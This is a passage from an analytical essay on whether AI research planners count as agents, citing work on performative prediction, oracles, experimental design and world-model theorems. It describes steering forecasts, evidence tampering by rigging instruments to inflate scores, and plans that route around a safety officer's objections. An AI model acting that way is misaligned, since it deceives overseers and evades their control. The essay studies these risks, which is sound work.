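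The best examples of predicting an effect without choosing it come from work on performative prediction, the study of forecasts that change what they forecast. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy. Some forecasts help to make themselves true, as when a website predicts that a visitor will like a video and therefore displays it prominently. Others undermine themselves, as when an app predicts light traffic on a road and drivers switch to that road, making the traffic heavier.

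In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can come true even when publishing it affects the outcome. If the outcome changes with the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes.

Suppose the battery planner forecasts the share of next week's bench time that technicians will spend on experiment A, the chemical analysis. In this invented example, they spend 30% of their time on A if the forecast is 0%, and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds half a point, because they book equipment to match the forecast. The outcome is 0.3 + 0.5 × the forecast, so only a forecast of 60% comes true.

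A planner that works this out and publishes 60% doubles the time spent on experiment A compared with a forecast of zero. It has both predicted and caused the increase. But if accuracy is all that guides the planner, it picked 60% because every other number would have been wrong, not to get more of A done.

A planner with no information about its own influence can arrive at the same forecast. It publishes 30% and observes 45%, then publishes 45% and observes 52.5%, and so on, halving its distance from 60% each week. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a general version of this process, in which developers keep retraining a model on the data its last version produced. They give conditions under which the process settles, including a limit on how strongly the data respond to the model. Each round treats the latest data as fixed, so the procedure never accounts for the model's influence on them.

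The two planners publish the same number, so an observer who sees only the forecasts can't tell which planner understood its own effects. A good record of accuracy doesn't reveal this either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape the data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, meaning roughly that no feasible test could tell the predictions from the outcomes.

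#### When accuracy turns into steering

The innocent explanation of the 60% forecast depends on there being only one accurate answer. If the technicians tend to follow the crowd, either a 10% or a 90% forecast would come true if published, so the planner cannot choose between them on accuracy. If it publishes 90% because it would rather have experiment A done, it has chosen that forecast for its effect, even though the forecast is honest.

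Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this kind of influence steering, and they show how it can arise when the only aim is accuracy. They split a model's error after release into the error it would make if the world stayed as it is and the change in error caused by the world's response to the model. For example, the battery planner's average error might be 0.20 if the laboratory stayed as it is, but fall by 0.05, to 0.15, if the technicians respond to its forecasts in ways that make their behaviour easier to predict. Training that rewards low error after release therefore rewards the planner both for learning more about the laboratory and for steering it towards predictable behaviour.

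*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020), which founded the field, illustrates this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the score that a model gives it. The best model balances predicting the coin accurately against the bias that its own score adds. The more the model influences the coin, the more the best model differs from the one that ordinary training would produce.

An oracle can also influence events through its wording. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle programmed to give the answer most likely to come true, with a lot of freedom in how to phrase it, may well choose a phrasing that makes the answer come true. This is particularly unhelpful when people ask about risks, because they want predictions that help them prevent what is predicted. If the battery planner warns that a glovebox seal will fail in the third week, and a technician replaces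 the seal in time, the warning was useful even though the prediction turned out to be false.

Bengio and colleagues count self-fulfilling predictions, such as election forecasts that influence the result, as a possible "agentic effect" of an AI. They propose having the AI make predictions about an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence. Like Armstrong's erased episodes, this should remove the incentive to steer outcomes, but it doesn't remove the influence, since Armstrong's network still changed profits whenever anyone read its forecasts. The word "agentic" therefore fits steering better than mere influence. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) similarly says that advice from an AI without situational awareness, the knowledge of its own circumstances, could still become a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy.

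#### Why a plan differs from a forecast

These examples only partly support the defenders of planners, because people ask for a research plan to help decide what the laboratory will do, not to forecast what it would do anyway. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that people sometimes make predictions to influence events, for example when they predict that a patient will fall ill so that doctors can prevent it. Research plans are much closer to this medical case.

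Armstrong makes a similar distinction between questions. The worst questions for his second design, an oracle that knows people will read its answers, are those where giving an answer makes an unlikely outcome likely. The oracle is then "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it". Questions about events that have already happened, but whose results are still unknown, are much better. "Did lithium plating occur in this cell?" is such a question, unlike "which experiment should we run next?"

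He discusses using such an oracle to choose research. A user asks which of a thousand projects is most likely to succeed. Funding only the recommended project would leave nothing to compare it with, so the user also funds another at random and rewards the oracle if its choice does better. The user's idea of "better" can be entirely subjective. This is a sensible way to get useful advice, but the reward depends on what happens after people act on the answer, so an oracle that picks its answers to earn the reward is selecting them for their results.

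So writing a plan is an action for some planners and not for others. As with Carlsmith's definition, a planner acts if it picks its words for their effect on the laboratory, but not if it merely writes what a competent electrochemist would write. The example of the retyped DNA sequence shows that if a planner chose the sequence for its effects, having a typist retype it doesn't undo that choice, but we can't tell from the example which kind of planner we have.

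### How much choice the executor keeps

Most executors decide more than a typist does, and counting bits gives a rough measure of how much more. Armstrong limits his second oracle to a fixed list of answers, because a short answer leaves it little room to persuade someone to release it. He counts bits to limit how much hidden information an answer could carry. A bit is one choice between two equally likely options, so one choice from 1,024 equally likely options carries 10 bits (2¹⁰ = 1,024). The same arithmetic gives an estimate of how a planner and an executor divide the decisions.

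Suppose the battery researchers could follow any of 1,024 plans and have no prior preference. A planner that narrows these to one has made 10 bits of selection. A reviewer who may only accept or reject that plan adds at most 1 bit. If the planner instead offers a shortlist of four, it has cut the field by a factor of 256, which is 8 bits of selection, and the executor makes the remaining 2 bits by choosing from the shortlist.

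| What the planner hands over | Bits the planner has decided | Bits left to the executor |
|---|---|---|
| One plan, which the executor must follow | 10 | 0 |
| One plan, which a reviewer may reject | 10 | At most 1 |
| A shortlist of 4 | 8 | 2 |
| A shortlist of 32 | 5 | 5 |
| All 1,024 plans, unranked | 0 | 10 |

A reviewer contributes a full bit of information per plan only by rejecting about half of the plans. One who accepts 95% of them contributes about 0.29 bits per plan on average, because the decision is usually predictable. The typist in Yudkowsky's example is an extreme case. DNA has four letters, so each letter carries up to 2 bits, and a 1,000-letter sequence carries up to 2,000 bits. The typist adds at most 1 bit by deciding whether to send it.

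The count also helps with a disagreement about short plans. Ngo suggested that a system trained to give only a brief, high-level description of a plan might be different from one that fills in every detail. Yudkowsky replied that he could easily build a very safe planner of that sort, and wrote a one-line program that prints an instruction telling Ngo to save the world. His point was that the danger depends on how hard the system has to work to find the plan, and that this program is safe because it does no such work.

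If a planner picks a solvent from a million candidates and writes only "Use this solvent", it has still done about 20 bits of selection, so a short plan doesn't show that the planner did little. But the plan leaves the technician to decide which cell to open, how long to rinse it and what to measure, and those decisions might easily come to another 20 bits. A two-hundred-line protocol would have settled most of them. Ngo's proposal therefore reduces the planner's share of the decisions, though it can leave the hardest one with the planner.

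#### What the bits leave out

The count gives every choice equal weight, even though some matter more than others. Choosing one of four rinsing solvents takes 2 bits and may hardly matter. Deciding whether to cut open the last surviving cell from a faulty batch takes 1 bit, but cutting it open is irreversible. A reviewer who can veto that cut might well have more control over the research than a technician who makes dozens of choices about solvents.

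It also matters who wrote the candidate plans. If the researchers wrote all 1,024, the planner chose within limits they set. If the planner wrote them, it also decided which options were left out, which the 10 bits don't measure. A planner that favours the sensor could offer a shortlist of four plans that all begin by building the sensor. The researchers would still have 2 bits of choice, but none over whether to build it.

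The total also depends on how finely someone distinguishes between options. If each of the 1,024 plans came in 1,024 variants with slightly different rinsing times, the planner's choice would grow from 10 bits to 20, although the research would barely change. Bits are therefore useful for comparing two ways of dividing the same set of decisions, but they are a poor absolute measure of how much a planner controls.

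A laboratory can also consult the planner many times, and a few bits per answer can add up to a lot of information. Armstrong's solution for several oracles is to check and reward each answer before asking for the next.

### What people do with their choices

These figures are upper limits, since a reviewer who could reject a plan may not read it carefully. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what happens when people can change an AI's plan, its execution, or both. The study recruited 347 people online and analysed the results of 248, after excluding those who failed attention checks or produced unusually poor plans. Each person worked on six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, booking a flight and setting an alarm. GPT-3.5-turbo, an early and by now very weak language model, wrote the plans and carried them out in a simulation. Three of the six plans were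 correct and three were flawed.

Some participants could edit the plan before execution, some could correct each action during execution, some could do both, and some could do neither. The AI reached a correct result in 54% of tasks with no human involvement, 53% when people supervised only the execution, 47% when they edited only the plan, and 56% when they did both. The overall differences were not statistically significant.

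Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, but they often changed the wrong ones. The alarm plan was correct from the start, and without human involvement the AI carried it out successfully 95% of the time. When people could edit the plan and then had to let the AI carry it out, success fell to 75%. Editing slightly improved the flawed currency plan but lowered the quality of the plans overall.

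People also put too much trust in plausible plans. Among participants who couldn't edit the plans, 79% to 97% said they trusted each flawed plan to give a correct result. One participant said they had mostly left the default plans alone because they "looked fine", though a couple had clearly needed another look. A veto from reviewers like these would convey far less than 1 bit of information.

People can reject or rewrite a plan, but in this study they usually believed it, and their changes did as much harm as good. This counts against the argument that a human in the middle makes the combined system less agentic. Still, even a bad edit takes control away from the planner. After people edited the alarm plan, the AI that wrote it had less influence over the outcome, even though the edits didn't bring anyone closer to what they wanted.

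The study is only indirect evidence about research. Its participants were crowdworkers with simulated bank accounts, and most experienced scientists would probably examine an experimental protocol more critically. But a research plan can be much harder to check than an alarm setting. In the comments on Ngo and Yudkowsky's conversation, one reader doubted that people too stupid to come up with a plan for molecular machines could tell a good plan from a booby trap.

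### What a laboratory adds to the text

The person's skill doesn't matter in the retyping example, but it does in most laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much. It reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, they worked alone on basic biology tasks, including growing cells and assembling pieces of DNA. All of them could use the internet, but only 77 could also use leading AI models.

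AI help made no significant difference to whether participants completed the core set of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

One explanation is tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. Keeping cells free of contamination and judging by eye whether they are healthy may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. If tacit knowledge is the explanation, a planner that depends on an unskilled technician can do less than its plans suggest, because the technician cannot carry them out.

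But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. The AI group ordered its first materials sooner than the other group, but ordered the correct ones at about the same rate. A skilled technician who followed the wrong advice would have failed too, so these failures don't show how much an executor adds.

So few people in either group finished that the trial also had little chance of detecting a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success on the core tasks. Participants with AI got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI help multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore compatible with anything from a slight handicap to a large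 benefit. Participants used models from mid-2025.

The participants also consulted the models rather than following a finished plan. Each task came with a goal but no protocol, so participants had to decide what to ask, which answers to believe and which materials to pick from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They kept nearly all the choices that a detailed plan would have made for them, so the trial can't show how much a planner controls when novices follow its protocol line by line.

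A technician's skill can vary independently of how much they choose, and only choosing gives them a share in deciding what the laboratory does. A clumsy technician who tries to follow every instruction limits what the planner can achieve but decides very little. Replacing that technician with an expert who can carry out any of the 1,024 plans, and who insists on choosing among them, could increase what the planner can achieve while reducing its share of the decisions.

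### Executors that take instructions literally

In the currency task in the study by He and colleagues, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The AI's plan put both transactions into a single step. The software that carried out the plan followed it literally, turning each step into exactly one action, so it made one transaction and dropped the other. Unless the plan was edited, the task failed every time, even when people supervised the execution, because by then they could no longer add a step.

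A bank clerk with the same plan would presumably have made both transactions, or at least asked. People fill gaps in instructions without being told to, and this is a large part of what a technician adds to a research plan. If the battery plan says "open the cell and analyse the electrode", a technician knows to discharge the cell first, but a literal executor needs that step written down. The planner, or whoever checks its work, therefore has to settle many details that a person would have handled at the bench, so more of the decisions are made in the plan.

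Literal executors are not necessarily reliable, though. In the same study, the AI had a correct and complete plan in 717 cases and still got the wrong result in 235 of them, or about a third. Most of the errors were wrong details, such as an incorrect value for a setting, or failures to produce a valid action. In the trip-planning task, the plan was correct but the AI often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Human supervision raised its success rate there from 6% to 23%. Such errors reduce the planner's control over the outcome, much as the ice under the mouse did in the experiment described earlier, but they don't let the executor decide what the outcome should be.

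However, some AI executors, like ProtoPilot, are not literal and do much of the planning themselves. A capable AI agent given only the question "why do these cells fade?" could make all 10 bits of selection among the battery plans.

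## Does planning research require a long-range model of the world?

Ngo and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much agency science takes. Both thought an AI might become superhuman at proving theorems without being much of an agent, but Yudkowsky expected science to be harder to separate from agency. A computer can check a proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. A scientific AI also has to form hypotheses about the real world, so it needs some model of it. And it often has to design experiments, which in his view is already planning, because the AI searches for a set-up whose consequences would distinguish between the hypotheses.

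Ngo replied that modelling the real world is a matter of degree, ranging from physics equations that are barely distinguishable from mathematics to people running around in bodies. He thought causal impact came in degrees too, and that good science takes much less of it than running a company. Yudkowsky answered that the amount of impact matters less than the machinery needed to produce it. Asking people in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine, he said, is not much different from asking them for a hundred million. He accepted that an AI which only analyses data from a particle collider it neither built nor ran lacks something that an experimenter has. But that concession doesn't apply to a research planner, because its job is to propose the next experiment.

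The theory of experimental design makes the disagreement more precise by specifying what a planner has to know to choose an experiment well and what the planner gains by looking further ahead.

### What one experiment is worth

Expected information gain is the usual measure of how much an experiment would teach. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) credits it to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who proposed it in 1956. For an experiment e, possible results r and hypotheses h, the gain in bits is

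EIG(e) = the average of log₂ [ P(r | h, e) / P(r | e) ]

The fraction divides the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true by the probability of that result before anyone knows which hypothesis is true. The average weights every pair of hypothesis and result by its probability, and it equals the expected fall in uncertainty about the hypotheses.

The earlier battery example assigned a number of bits to each experiment. This version calculates the bits from probabilities, which are also invented. The two hypotheses are still equally likely. Experiment A, the chemical analysis, comes out positive with probability 0.9 if plating is the cause and 0.1 if electrolyte breakdown is. Its overall probability of a positive result is therefore 0.5.

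If plating is the cause, a positive result contributes log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.848. A negative result contributes log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.322, which is below zero because the result is evidence for the wrong cause. The average is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322 = 0.53 bits, and by symmetry it is the same if the cause is electrolyte breakdown. For experiment B, the charging test, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the gain is only 0.03 bits. Option C, building the sensor, gains 0 bits because building it provides no information about why the cells fade. A planner that looks one step ahead therefore picks A, which has the largest immediate gain.

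This planner gives even odds on the result of A, and if it were certain of the result there would be no point in running the experiment. It needs a conditional prediction, such as "if plating is the cause, the analysis will probably find metallic lithium". Its whole model of the world for choosing between A and B consists of five numbers: the prior probability and two probabilities for each experiment. That is very near the mathematical end of Ngo's scale, although in real research a person or another system has to supply the numbers, which takes a good deal of knowledge of chemistry.

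*Active Inference with People* (2026) describes information gain as a purely epistemic objective, and contrasts it with experiments that aim for particular outcomes, such as clinical trials that try to give patients the best treatment. The difference matters for goal-directedness. A planner rewarded for every positive result would favour a contaminated test that comes out positive 95% of the time under either hypothesis. A planner that maximises information gain would score that test at zero, because the result does not help distinguish the hypotheses. So it has no preference between plating and electrolyte breakdown as the answer. It does still favour a laboratory that knows the answer over one that doesn't, and this starts to matter when it plans several steps ahead.

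### Looking two steps ahead

Once the sensor exists, the researchers can run a much sharper test, which comes out positive with probability 0.99 under plating and 0.01 under electrolyte breakdown. That test yields 0.92 bits. If the laboratory has time for two steps, and repeated tests err independently, the options compare like this:

| Two-step plan | Expected information gain |
|---|---|
| B, then B again | 0.06 bits |
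| A, then B | 0.54 bits |
| A, then A on another cell | 0.74 bits |
| C, then the sensor test | 0.92 bits |

A planner that looks two steps ahead picks C, but a one-step planner never does, however often the researchers consult it, because it gives C a score of zero every time.

One-step planning is often good enough. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (2009) explains that choosing measurements one at a time gains at least a constant fraction of the most information possible, as long as returns diminish. Returns diminish for A, whose second run adds only 0.21 bits, and running it twice yields about four-fifths as much information as the sensor plan. But the sensor and its test don't meet this condition because each is worthless without the other. If A weren't available, the one-step planner would run B twice and learn about a sixteenth as much as the two-step planner.

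The two-step planner's recommendation to acquire the sensor follows from information gain and a slightly longer planning horizon, without any instruction to acquire equipment. This makes the sensor an instrumental goal, though a very modest one. With a longer horizon, the goal becomes more general. Suppose the laboratory has ten separate questions like this one, time for eleven steps, and a sensor it can reuse. Without the sensor, the best it can do is run A once for each question and once more for one of them, which yields about 5.5 bits. With the sensor, it gets 9.2 bits. The same reasoning favours acquiring money, bench time and access to data, because they help with almost any question.

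I would be odd to find this sinister in itself, since a competent colleague would also ask for the sensor.

The sensor is also only a request, and the researchers can penalize it. If they set the penalty above 0.18 bits, the two-step planner goes back to running A twice.

Huan and Marzouk (2016), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design via approximate dynamic programming*, compared a one-step planner with a far-sighted one in a simulation. A vehicle searches along a line for the source of a chemical leak. It takes two measurements, and every movement lowers its score. The air is still at first, then a wind carries the plume to the right. The one-step planner usually drove left, towards the plume, and then had to follow it back to the right. The far-sighted planner usually drove right at once, which gave a poor first reading but put it in a good position when the plume arrived.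 Over 1,000 simulated runs, the far-sighted planner's average score (information gained minus penalties) was 0.15, compared with 0.07 for the one-step planner.

The far-sighted planner did better because it accounted for the wind when choosing its first move. Similarly, a battery planner that recommends the sensor has to consider whether the parts will arrive, whether the technician can build it, and whether money will be left for the test. A longer horizon therefore tends to make the model broader too.

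Planning several steps ahead can also require the planner to model itself. Huan and Marzouk's method works backwards from the last experiment, so the value of the first step includes the value of the best later choices. The sensor is worth building only if someone later chooses to run the sensor test. If the planner writes both steps into the plan, it only has to assume that the technician will follow it. If it expects the researchers to come back for more advice, it has to predict what it will tell them. That prediction is a small part of the self-modelling that Ngo thought a scientific AI might do without.

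Developers have practical reasons to keep planning horizons short. With three options and two possible results each, there are 6 branches for one step, 36 for two and about 60 million for ten. *PASOA* (2024) notes that multi-step methods add complexity and don't always perform better. But a planner can also be trained in advance to make far-sighted choices. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* uses a neural network that picks each experiment based on the history so far, and trains it to maximise the total gain over the sequence. Such a network can behave as if it looked ahead without working through the branches each time.

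Ngo suggested that training could keep an AI's time horizon short. An AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days might lose track of what it was doing over a month. Yudkowsky considered such limits a sensible precaution but not a dependable one. He recalled a language model trained on windows of about 380 tokens (pieces of words) that later worked with about 4,000.

### The Scientist AI research cycle

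Bengio and colleagues claim that a non-agent can design experiments. To support this, they describe a cycle in which their Scientist AI starts from observed data and keeps a probability distribution over the theories that could explain the data. It uses this distribution to propose informative experiments. People perform or simulate the experiments and add the observations to the data, and the cycle repeats.

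There are far too many possible experiments to score one by one, so the design includes a neural network that generates experiments and proposes those with a higher information gain more often. A separate network estimates the gain from the description of an experiment. Its training examples come from a procedure that needs no laboratory:

1. An exploratory version of the generator proposes an experiment, such as A.
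2. The Scientist AI draws a relevant theory from its distribution, such as lithium plating.
3. It draws a result that the experiment might give if the theory were true, such as a positive one.

The Scientist AI then computes the two probabilities in the formula for information gain, here 0.9 and 0.5. The logarithm of their ratio, 0.85, becomes the target for the estimator. Other draws for the same experiment give a target of −2.32. A network that learns the average over the draws estimates 0.53 bits for A.

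This procedure scores one experiment at a time, so the generator would rarely propose the sensor. If it proposed experiments in proportion to their gain, it would propose A about 95% of the time, B about 5%, and C never. But the result depends on what counts as one experiment. If the generator can propose "build the sensor, then run the sensor test" as a single experiment, that scores 0.92 bits and becomes its most frequent proposal. Builders who want a short horizon therefore have to limit both how many experiments the system plans and how much a single experiment can include.

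Bengio and colleagues list short planning horizons as one way to keep an AI from forming complex and dangerous plans. They also concede that asking the Scientist AI for action plans could introduce some agency and bring back the risks of instrumental goals, even if the system has no formal reward. A research plan is an action plan, so the same concern applies to research planners.

#### Tampering with the evidence

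Bengio and colleagues warn that an AI designing experiments might tamper with the sources of its information gain. The battery figures help show when tampering would raise a plan's score. Suppose a plan includes a "calibration" that makes the instrument report metallic lithium every time. A planner that knows this and applies the formula correctly scores the plan at zero, because the reading is the same under either hypothesis.

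Now suppose the score comes from a program that still uses the working instrument's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Two runs of the rigged instrument always agree, so the program assigns plating a probability of 98.8% and records a gain of about 0.9 bits. Two runs of the working instrument gain 0.74 bits on average, because they sometimes disagree. If the planner selects plans by the recorded gain, a plan to rig the instrument scores higher than an honest experiment.

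Bengio and colleagues propose excluding such interference from the experiments under consideration. They would also reuse the imaginary world they propose for the AI's forecasts, in which the AI is absent. This seems workable for plans that would alter the AI's code. It is harder for plans that would alter instruments, because a useful planner must be able to recommend recalibrating a faulty instrument, and in a written plan that may look much like rigging it. A narrow model offers some protection. A planner that models only the chemistry of the cell can't work out that rigging the instrument would raise its score, though it also can't notice that the instrument is faulty.

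### Must a good planner contain a world model?

Critics could accept that modest planners can work with small models and short horizons, but still argue that very good ones can't. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem that supports part of this view.

The theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal and chooses actions in an environment with a finite number of states. The agent can see the current state, has at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other. The probabilities that govern the environment don't change, and the agent doesn't choose at random. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to either carry out every step of a repair or find an engineer and report the fault.

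The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, so δ = 0.1 means at least 90% of the best achievable chance. A world model, in this theorem, is an estimate of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues show that the agent's choices are enough to determine each P with an error of at most

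√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is 0.9 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.14 for n = 11 and at most 0.045 for n = 101. The model has to become more accurate as the agent masters longer goals. Even an agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals with 901 steps must have a model accurate to within 0.045.

#### Reading the model from the agent's choices

The proof works by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose that charging a cell quickly causes plating with probability 0.9, and an observer wants to know whether the agent's behaviour reflects this. The observer asks the agent to press one of two buttons and then do 20 quick charges. If it pressed the left button, it succeeds when plating occurs at most r times, and if it pressed the right, when plating occurs more than r times.

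The observer repeats the question with different values of r. At r = 17, the right button has a 68% chance of success, so a competent agent presses it. At r = 18, the left button has a 61% chance, so the agent switches. The observer can infer a probability of about 0.9 from the switch at 18 out of 20, although the agent never stated one. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so the bound depends on δ.

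Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered model still had a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The result is different for agents that only pursue goals they can reach with their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover even a partial model from such an agent's choices, because the agent only needs to know which action is best. In the battery laboratory, someone following a card that reads "always run A" would make the same first choice as the one-step planner.

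#### From world models back to agents

The proof doesn't depend on who performs the actions. It concerns the rule for choosing an action given a situation and a goal, and a planner that advises a reliable technician has such a rule. So the critics are at least right that a planner must contain a model of the environment if it gives good advice on a wide enough range of long tasks in that environment.

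The theorem shows that competent agents have world models, but it doesn't show that everything with a world model is an agent. Richens and colleagues themselves describe passive oracles as essentially world models, and mention them as a proposal for avoiding agents. They also point out that the theorem shows only that a model is encoded in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan.

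A world model makes an agent easier to build. According to Richens and colleagues, an accurate world model is enough to find good strategies for any well-defined objective, without further experience of the environment. A planner that can identify the most informative experiment may therefore have much of what it would need to pursue a very different goal if given one.

Research also fits the theorem's assumptions rather badly. Cutting open a cell is irreversible, so the laboratory can't get from every state to every other. Researchers also can't see the state of the cell, which is why they run experiments. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything and agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. It also shows that, for agents that don't choose at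 random, goals that offer a choice between two sequences are enough to recover the model.

Cifuentes acknowledges that the extension to hidden states is peculiar because its goals refer to the true state of the environment, so an agent can achieve one without ever finding out. If the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, the agent can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For a battery planner, a goal of the first kind might be "the cell contains metallic lithium", and one of the second kind "the notebook records metallic lithium". The second goal requires a model of the notebook, but not necessarily of the cell. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly.

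The theorem also sets no minimum on how much of the world a planner must model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a model has to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. For a battery planner, those might be the cells, the instruments and the order in which a technician can use them. This is close to Ngo's view that modelling comes in degrees. Yudkowsky worried about where demand would lead, because he thought the profitable tasks looked much more dangerous than theorem-proving.

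### How well current models predict experiments

Current AI models predict the results of new experiments better than chance, but with large errors. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 405 questions about recent studies in physics, chemistry and biology. The models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, and human experts answered about 20% correctly.

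The experts were much better than the models at recognising which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models scored about 20% regardless of how predictable they considered the result. This is a serious weakness in a planner, because estimating information gain requires accurate probabilities. A planner that wrongly believes the charging test B has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 will rate it at 0.53 bits instead of 0.03. It may then recommend B over A because B is cheaper.

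More recent models still perform poorly at this, even with tools. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents up to eight hours, a graphics processor and web access to predict how experimental conditions would rank by their measured results. A perfect ranking scores 1 and random rankings average 0. On 100 tasks from published studies, the thirteen agent set-ups scored between 0.227 and 0.478. These scores may understate how well agents predict ordinary experiments, because Tu and colleagues chose the tasks partly for their difficulty, which they judged mainly by how well GPT-6 Astra did in pilot runs.

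They also used 16 tasks from unpublished experiments, selected without looking at any model's scores. In one, agents had to rank ten lithium salt solutions by how well they conduct ions, a task similar to the battery example. Twelve of the thirteen set-ups did significantly better than chance on these tasks overall.

The agents' rankings agreed with one another more than with the measurements (0.52 compared with 0.33), which suggests that they shared mistaken rules of thumb. This counts against simply asking several models to vote on a research plan, since they may all be wrong in the same way. Extra computation didn't detectably help. GPT-6 Astra took nearly five times as long at its highest reasoning setting as at its medium one, without scoring higher. In the runs that fell short, agents often simulated something that was easy to calculate but had little effect on the result.

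Models' predictions are better in machine learning. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs, then asked five models to predict how each change would affect the program's score. The best of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). Using a simple statistical model, Bansal and colleagues estimate that picking its top-ranked idea would achieve about 70% of the gain from the best idea available.

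All five models underestimated large effects, and Claude Opus 5.5 predicted only about 60% of their actual size. A planner with this bias would tend to undervalue ambitious options, perhaps including new equipment.

Bansal and colleagues also had two models carry out the same ideas. The results were nearly the same in 58 of 66 cases. Precise ideas gave the same result with either model, but open-ended ideas sometimes led the two models to run effectively different experiments. This fits the earlier point that a detailed plan leaves the executor little to decide, at least where the executor is software and the experiment is a program.

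Small, specialized models can sometimes make useful forecasts. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes small models trained on 11,488 pairs of research ideas to predict which idea in each pair would do better on a benchmark. After training, they could outperform leading general-purpose models at this task. A system that only compares two ideas can therefore do part of a planner's work.

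These studies test whether a model can predict what will happen in an experiment, but a planner estimating information gain needs to know how likely each result would be under each hypothesis. A planner could know these probabilities perfectly for experiment A and still guess its result correctly only half the time. Human experts predicted results no better than the models overall in *SciPredict*, yet experts regularly plan successful research.

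Long plans require a better model of the world because errors accumulate. If a plan depends on five predictions in a row, each with an independent 82% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is only 37%. Much of the usefulness of current planners probably comes from short-range predictions and from people who report the results before the next prediction is due. Better forecasting would make longer plans worthwhile, which would lead to more requests for equipment like the sensor.

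## Can a system search for effective plans without being an agent?

A planner that predicts experimental results well must still search for a plan worth recommending, because most possible plans are useless. If it selects plans by their predicted outcomes, it is doing consequentialist search, a term unrelated to the ethical theory of consequentialism.

A reader of the 2021 conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky traced this use of the word to a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky, which illustrates it with chimpanzees. An experimenter locks food in a transparent box, locks the key to that box in another one, and so on, to make a chain of five boxes. A second chain of five boxes leads to nothing. Chimpanzees can learn to work backwards from the food and choose the key that starts the right chain. A planner could do the same reasoning, write "take the left key", and leave someone else to open the boxes.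 Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether doing only the reasoning already makes a system an agent, or nearly one.

### The plan or the planner

Yudkowsky held that the work itself is consequentialist, no matter what does it, and he tried to rule out exceptions. If a planner picks plans that people will approve, it is selecting for an outcome, namely approval. If it picks plans that will succeed when people follow them, it is selecting for success. And if its plans lead to no outcome in particular, following them is no better than lying on the ground and twitching at random.

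He also suggested imagining a broken time machine that emits whatever output will lead to more paperclips. The machine has no mind, but its output would still include ways to stop people from switching it off if those led to more paperclips, because whether a plan works is a fact about the world. A strong enough search for plans that work will find such plans, whatever does the searching.

Soares, who was moderating, summarised this by saying that the consequentialism is in the plan, not in the thinking behind it. His example was a plan for founding a company that makes its owner rich in almost any circumstances. Such a plan can only succeed if it includes ways to notice and respond to rivals and setbacks. A battery plan that reliably leads to finding the cause by June would similarly need instructions for what to do if the supplier is late, the glovebox breaks or the money runs out.

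This weakens one of the supporters' arguments for the split, that an agent keeps acting until the world matches its goal, whereas a planner writes its plan and stops. A plan can include instructions to persist, and a technician who follows them will keep working towards the goal long after the planner has stopped. Soares added that a plan which corrects for obstacles will, by default, tend to correct for human interference as well. For example, if the safety officer is an obstacle, the battery plan might include an instruction to ask the deputy instead.

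The argument is strong for the planner and technician together, but weaker for the planner alone. If the researchers discard the plan, they also discard all its contingencies.

### A planner for imaginary situations

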